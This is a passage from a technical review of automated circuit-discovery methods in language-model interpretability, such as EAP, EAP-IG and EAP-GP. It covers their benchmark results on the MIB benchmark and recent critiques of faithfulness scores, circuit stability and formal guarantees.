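Hanna and colleagues used EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching of each edge separately to find circuits for six tasks, then tested how faithful the circuits were. They chose edges with a greedy search, which starts at the output node and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. They did this because taking only the top-scoring edges can leave a node with no path to the output. They looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

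| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP's circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG does far better |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | EAP-IG has a large lead, which grows with circuit size |
| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG leads by at least 0.2 at every size |
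| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" → "42" or higher | EAP-IG leads by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | Both exceed 0.8 but trail exact patching up to 500 edges |
| IOI | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | Both level off near 0.6; exact patching passes 0.8 |

EAP failed on subject–verb agreement largely because it scored one essential edge, from the embedding to the first MLP layer, too low. Many heads in its circuits had no incoming edges, so they received only corrupted input and contributed nothing. After Hanna and colleagues removed these heads, the circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty.

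On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, while EAP was only halfway there and exact patching also fell short. Hanna and colleagues are somewhat suspicious of this result because the circuit may be missing heads that hurt performance. The IOI result is the clearest sign that gradients lose something, although the gap there appeared only when the researchers scored edges by logit difference, not by KL divergence.

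EAP-IG also matched or beat EAP in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. In these larger models, measuring the circuits' faithfulness took longer than finding the circuits.

Researchers now use EAP-IG routinely. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses it to look for the edges that make language models overstate their confidence in their answers, and *MINAR* (2026) adapts EAP and EAP-IG to graph neural networks, which process graphs of linked items instead of text. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how steering changes a model's refusals, computes each gradient at the middle of its step instead of the end. This makes the integral's error shrink much faster as the number of steps grows, with no extra computation, though Hanna and colleagues' results suggest that a more accurate integral may not produce a better circuit.

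### Integrating over activations

EAP-IG blends whole prompts, so every activation in the model changes at once. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks, Rager and colleagues, instead blends a node's own clean and corrupted outputs while the input stays clean. This is closer to what patching does, but a change in one layer affects all the layers after it, so the method has to handle each layer separately and needs more compute for deeper models. On Hanna and colleagues' six tasks, it was slower than EAP-IG and found about equally faithful circuits.

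It can also miss an OR gate. If x and y come from different layers and neither affects the other, y stays at 1 while x moves from 0 to 1. The slope is zero at all five points, so both inputs score 0, as they do with EAP.

Marks and colleagues designed the method for much smaller units than heads. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, which a whole attention head often lacks. Marks and colleagues make each feature a node, and add error nodes for what the autoencoder misses. They report that the resulting circuits are smaller and easier to interpret than circuits of neurons. Gradient estimates make the approach practical, because patching thousands of features per layer one by one would be very slow. *Scaling sparse feature circuit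 finding for in-context learning* (2025) uses the same approach to study how models learn a task from examples in the prompt.

### Saturated gradients

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *EAP-GP* that EAP-IG only partly solves the flat-gradient problem. For one edge they examined on IOI, the gradient was close to zero along the first and last fifths of the straight path. When EAP-IG uses only five points along the path, some fall in these saturated regions and add almost nothing to the score.

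EAP-GP lets the model determine the path. It starts from the clean activation, finds the direction that brings the model's output towards its corrupted output fastest, and takes a step that way. Then it recalculates the direction and repeats. The score uses the average gradient along this path. Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on circuits with 2.5% of GPT-2 Small's edges, or about 810:

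| Method | IOI faithfulness | IOI time | Greater-Than faithfulness | Greater-Than time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

On IOI, EAP-GP closes most of the gap to the circuits from exact patching that Hanna and colleagues tested. It also does clearly better on subject–verb agreement and hypernymy, but Greater-Than and gender bias leave little room for improvement. It takes nearly five times as long as EAP-IG because finding each point on the path needs an extra forward and backward pass. Taking more than five steps sometimes makes the circuits worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to unstable gradients near the corrupted end of the path.

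No method is the obvious default, so it makes sense to try several on the same task. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP so that users can compare the methods' circuits.

### Token positions

All the methods so far normally give an edge one score for the whole prompt by adding up its effects at every token position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues identified two problems with this in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). An edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero, although it matters a lot at both. And an edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. To measure the first problem, they ranked GPT-2 Small's edges on IOI with and without cancellation between positions. The two rankings differed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9%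 for rankings made with the same method on different samples of prompts.

Position-aware EAP gives each edge a separate score at each position. It also adds edges that carry information from one position to another through an attention head. To score one of these, the method corrupts a single query, key or value vector, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output.

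Positions are hard to match when prompts differ in length. "The war" and "The Black Plague" play the same role in a sentence but take up different numbers of tokens. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide every prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and add up the scores within each span. A language model can choose the spans. When the researchers also told it which tokens mattered most to the model under study, the circuits were about as faithful as those based on spans chosen by people.

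They tested GPT-2 Small on Greater-Than and IOI, and Llama-3-8B on IOI and a test of gender bias. Position-aware circuits needed far fewer edges to reach high faithfulness, with an edge counted once for each position where the circuit includes it. The method requires the spans to appear in the same order in every prompt, which rules out a lot of ordinary text.

### Attribution followed by pruning

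Learned masks usually find sparser circuits than patching or attribution, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but they are slow to train. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) combines EAP with Edge Pruning, a learned-mask method, much as Syed and colleagues had combined EAP with ACDC. EAP first uses a very low threshold to remove the edges that are almost certainly irrelevant, and Edge Pruning then searches the rest.

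On IOI in GPT-2 Small, with about 94% of edges removed, EAP took 4 seconds and found a circuit with a logit difference of 3.13. Edge Pruning took 2,921 seconds and reached 3.48. The hybrid took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than Edge Pruning, and reached 3.42. Its KL divergence from the full model was 0.188, nearly the same as Edge Pruning's 0.190.

The hybrid circuit also kept all four S-inhibition heads, while EAP alone lost some of them when it cut as many edges. These heads have low individual scores, but a lenient EAP threshold keeps them for Edge Pruning, which evaluates edges together. Gu and colleagues tested only this one task and model, and they did not tune the EAP threshold, which matters because Edge Pruning can't recover an edge that EAP has removed.

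## What a faithfulness score shows about a circuit

Early comparisons of discovery methods measured how much of a hand-found circuit each method recovered. Hanna and colleagues showed that this measure can be misleading. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, and the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached only 51%.

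A circuit can contain nearly all the right heads and still lack an edge that the rest of the circuit depends on. On subject–verb agreement, at around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more than EAP-IG's with the circuit found by exact patching. It was still much less faithful than EAP-IG's, probably because it lacked an edge from the embedding.

The overlap between two circuits also doesn't reliably show whether their tasks share a mechanism. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both circuits divided by the number in either. The hypernymy and capital–country circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.58 for their nodes. The hypernymy circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital–country task, but the capital–country circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.2 on hypernymy.

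Even the toy programs, whose workings researchers know exactly, have no single correct circuit, because the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. In the program that calculates the fraction of "x"s, one edge carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Patching in a corrupted value therefore changes nothing, but zero ablation removes that information. Conmy and colleagues included this edge in their reference circuit, so methods that used corrupted values could not recover the whole circuit. Miller and colleagues corrected the reference circuits for both toy programs to match the ablation and found that edge-level versions of ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring all recovered them perfectly.

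### The MIB benchmark

Researchers can measure faithfulness without a reference circuit, so they can compare methods on tasks that nobody has analysed by hand. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, uses faithfulness to compare methods on four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Every prompt has a fixed corrupted version, and a private test set prevents people from tuning their methods to the answers.

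One circuit's faithfulness depends on its size, so MIB scores a method on a whole series of circuits. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the method's circuit when it may keep a share k of the edges. The two scores are

CPR = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

CMD = area between f(k) and the line f = 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that favour the right answer, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, penalises any departure from the model's own behaviour, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and join the points with straight lines. These are some of the CMD results:

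| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Multiple choice, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC Easy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
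| Uniform gradient sampling (learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – | – |

EAP-IG did best on average across the two scores, though plain EAP matched or beat it on several tasks when measured by CMD. EAP-IG's lead is clearer on CPR, where it scored 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2 2B and EAP scored 1.29. A CPR of 3.20 means the circuits' faithfulness averaged 3.2 across sizes, so they favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model does.

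Exact patching does not always score better than EAP and EAP-IG, even though it measures the effects they only estimate. It had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 Small but did badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. Testing edges one at a time can also mislead, as with the OR gate. Exact patching was too slow to run at all on the larger models.

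A low CMD score is weak evidence that a method's small circuits are faithful. The score is an area that gives equal weight to every part of the range from 0 to 100% of the edges, and circuits small enough to study take up only a small part of that range, at the low end. If a method's circuits were useless up to 2% of the edges and perfect from there on, its CMD would be 0.02, as good as almost any score in the table.

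The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task opened the benchmark to outside teams, three of which entered eight circuit discovery methods in total. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025) entered the combination of Edge Pruning and gradient scores that had done well on IOI. Across three pairs of models and tasks, its average CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG, and both had an average CMD of 0.03.

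Another entry, described in Arad and colleagues' report on the competition, changed how to build a circuit from EAP-IG's scores. An edge's score can be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, so the team resampled the training prompts many times and dropped edges whose sign kept changing. They also reserved a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and replaced greedy selection with an optimisation program. The entry's CMD scores were strong on IOI, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B it scored 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14.

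### From faithfulness to mechanism

People want faithful circuits because they hope to learn how the model works. They reason that ablating everything outside a circuit removes the task's information from the rest of the model, so if the behaviour survives, the circuit is enough to produce it. They add that a small circuit has little room for parts that do nothing, and conclude that a circuit that is both small and faithful is the mechanism the model uses.

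The last step is the weak one because the experiment measures what a circuit can do while the rest of the model supplies replacement values, whereas the conclusion is about the intact model. Several recent results bear on how large that gap is.

### Dependence on the ablation

Wang and colleagues obtained a score of 87% for the IOI circuit by ablating whole heads, treating each token position separately, and using mean values. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the procedure. When they ablated edges instead of heads, the median score rose well above 100%, which is awkward because Wang and colleagues' hypothesis describes edges at specific positions. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%. Scores were also much higher when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged than when they divided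 one average logit difference by the other.

One proposal is to make the ablation part of the claim. "These heads perform IOI" is too vague to test, but "These edges preserve the logit difference when every other edge carries its average value over prompts with three unrelated names" is specific enough. Two researchers who disagree about the score can then check whether they are asking the same question. Such a claim describes how the model behaves under that ablation and shouldn't be treated as a general fact about the model.

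Even when the ablation procedure is fixed, the IOI circuit's faithfulness score differs greatly from one prompt to the next, with a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore come from large overshoots and shortfalls that cancel out. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

### Instability across samples and settings

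If a circuit is the model's mechanism for a task, a slightly different set of prompts should give much the same circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tested this with EAP-IG on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and used each to find a circuit. The average Jaccard index between two such circuits was 0.561, which for circuits of 100 edges would mean about 72 shared edges. Newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts gave more stable circuits, with averages of 0.790 and 0.799.

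Some of this instability comes from the model. Méloux and colleagues patched each edge exactly in GPT-2 Small and found that its effect varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. EAP added more noise, and the standard deviation of its scores often exceeded their mean.

Changing the discovery method's settings can also change the circuit. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 10 edges and another found one of 28. Each circuit's answers differed from the model's on about a fifth of the prompts, but the Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that the circuits shared only three edges. On IOI, the index fell as low as 0.071, or one shared edge. This is weaker evidence because the IOI circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were already poor candidates for the mechanism.

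Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report stability alongside faithfulness, and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They note that the index counts every edge equally, so it can't show whether a circuit has a stable core and only its minor edges change. Reporting the index would still show readers how much of a published circuit might change with another sample.

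### Other versions of the task, and other tasks

A single circuit for a dataset makes sense only if the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately broke this assumption. They mixed addition problems with entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, EAP-IG circuits with 5% of the edges gave these results:

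| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The search had combined two mechanisms in one circuit. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. The faithfulness score did not show this, so anyone who saw only the last row might conclude that the model has one mechanism for both tasks.

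Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit from one variant stayed faithful on another. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only, and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts for retrieving the eighth. A circuit found on one sentence template may well not explain the whole task. One-way transfer doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, though, since one may contain the other.

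One proposed method clusters prompts that produce similar edge attribution scores, then finds a separate circuit for each cluster. The clusters serve as hypotheses about where the model's computation differs, and these hypotheses still need testing.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. They studied six tasks, including IOI, addition and ARC, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They defined a task's circuit as the nodes that ranked in the top 10% by attribution score for at least half of the task's 1,000 prompts. They then zero-ablated this circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

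When EAP-IG used whole heads and MLP layers as nodes, removing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than removing other tasks' circuits. With single MLP neurons as nodes, the gap was 29.4 points, but the neurons varied a lot between prompts. The task circuit contained a median of 3.9% of the neurons in a single prompt's circuit, compared with 88.6% of the nodes when these were heads and MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLP layers.

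Li and Subramani point out that models may use general-purpose components for many tasks. If so, these components are part of each task's mechanism, but listing them doesn't explain what is special about any one task. Edges may be more informative, because two tasks can use the same MLP layers but connect them differently. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 Small, edge circuits for different tasks often had a Jaccard index between 0.05 and 0.15, and most had almost no faithfulness on each other's tasks.

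### When the worse circuit scores higher

Better search only helps if circuits with better scores are actually better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They checked whether the circuit in each pair with the better faithfulness score, measured by KL divergence, also reproduced the model's behaviour better on new prompts.

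One circuit is "better" than another here only in the sense that it agrees more often with the model's answers or, on Greater-Than, gives more valid years. Geng and colleagues measured this under ablation too, replacing activations outside the circuit with those from other prompts. A pair of circuits counts as misranked when the one that does worse on this test has the better faithfulness score.

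They ran each discovery method 30 times on IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and a task about acronyms, then compared circuits from the same method. The table shows the share of misranked pairs for three kinds of ablation in the faithfulness score:

| Method | Values from other prompts | Mean values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
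| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

A coin toss would be wrong at most half the time, so the score is informative, but much less so with means or zeros. The first column makes the score look worse than it is, because following it in the misranked pairs lost an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, and with 100 test prompts, one point is a single prompt. Some of the misrankings are probably due to chance. Others may arise because KL divergence covers all the output probabilities, while the test scores only the final answer.

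Losses were larger in a separate experiment, in which Geng and colleagues swapped edges in and out of circuits found by hand, keeping each circuit the same size. On Greater-Than with zero ablation, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the better-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 points worse.

Their explanation is that ablation changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. A circuit may score well because it works well with the replacement values, even if it is a poorer copy of what the intact model does. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on two separate sets of prompts, with an average loss of 3.36 points. They restored the model's original activations on some of the edges outside the circuits and scored both circuits again. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, it involved only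 about 5% of the nodes that receive ablated inputs.

This is good evidence that the surrounding activations can determine which circuit scores best. It is weaker evidence of how often they do, because the researchers chose the cases and tried up to 50 restorations for each. Restored activations may also supply information that the circuit could not compute itself, so Geng and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnostic, not as a new score.

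### Circuits with formal guarantees

A stricter test requires a circuit to stay faithful for every replacement value within a defined range. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this with neural network verifiers, programs that prove statements about every input in a continuous region. The method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network, and the verifier proves that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount. One version of the proof covers all small changes to the input, and another covers every value the ablated activations could take as the input varies over a region. Circuits found by the usual sampling methods failed under even tiny changes.

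So far these guarantees cover only standard vision models from the verification literature, not language models. The computation required is a serious obstacle. Guaranteeing that no single component of a circuit can be removed can require a number of proofs that grows with the square of the number of components. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small, that would be about a billion proofs.

A guarantee of faithfulness also does not single out one circuit. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a small network that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and always outputs x₂. One component computes x₂ directly. A second computes x₁, and a third computes whether exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1; combining these two results also gives x₂. The first component alone and the other two together are both perfectly faithful on every input, and each circuit fails if any of its components is removed,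 but the two circuits share no components.
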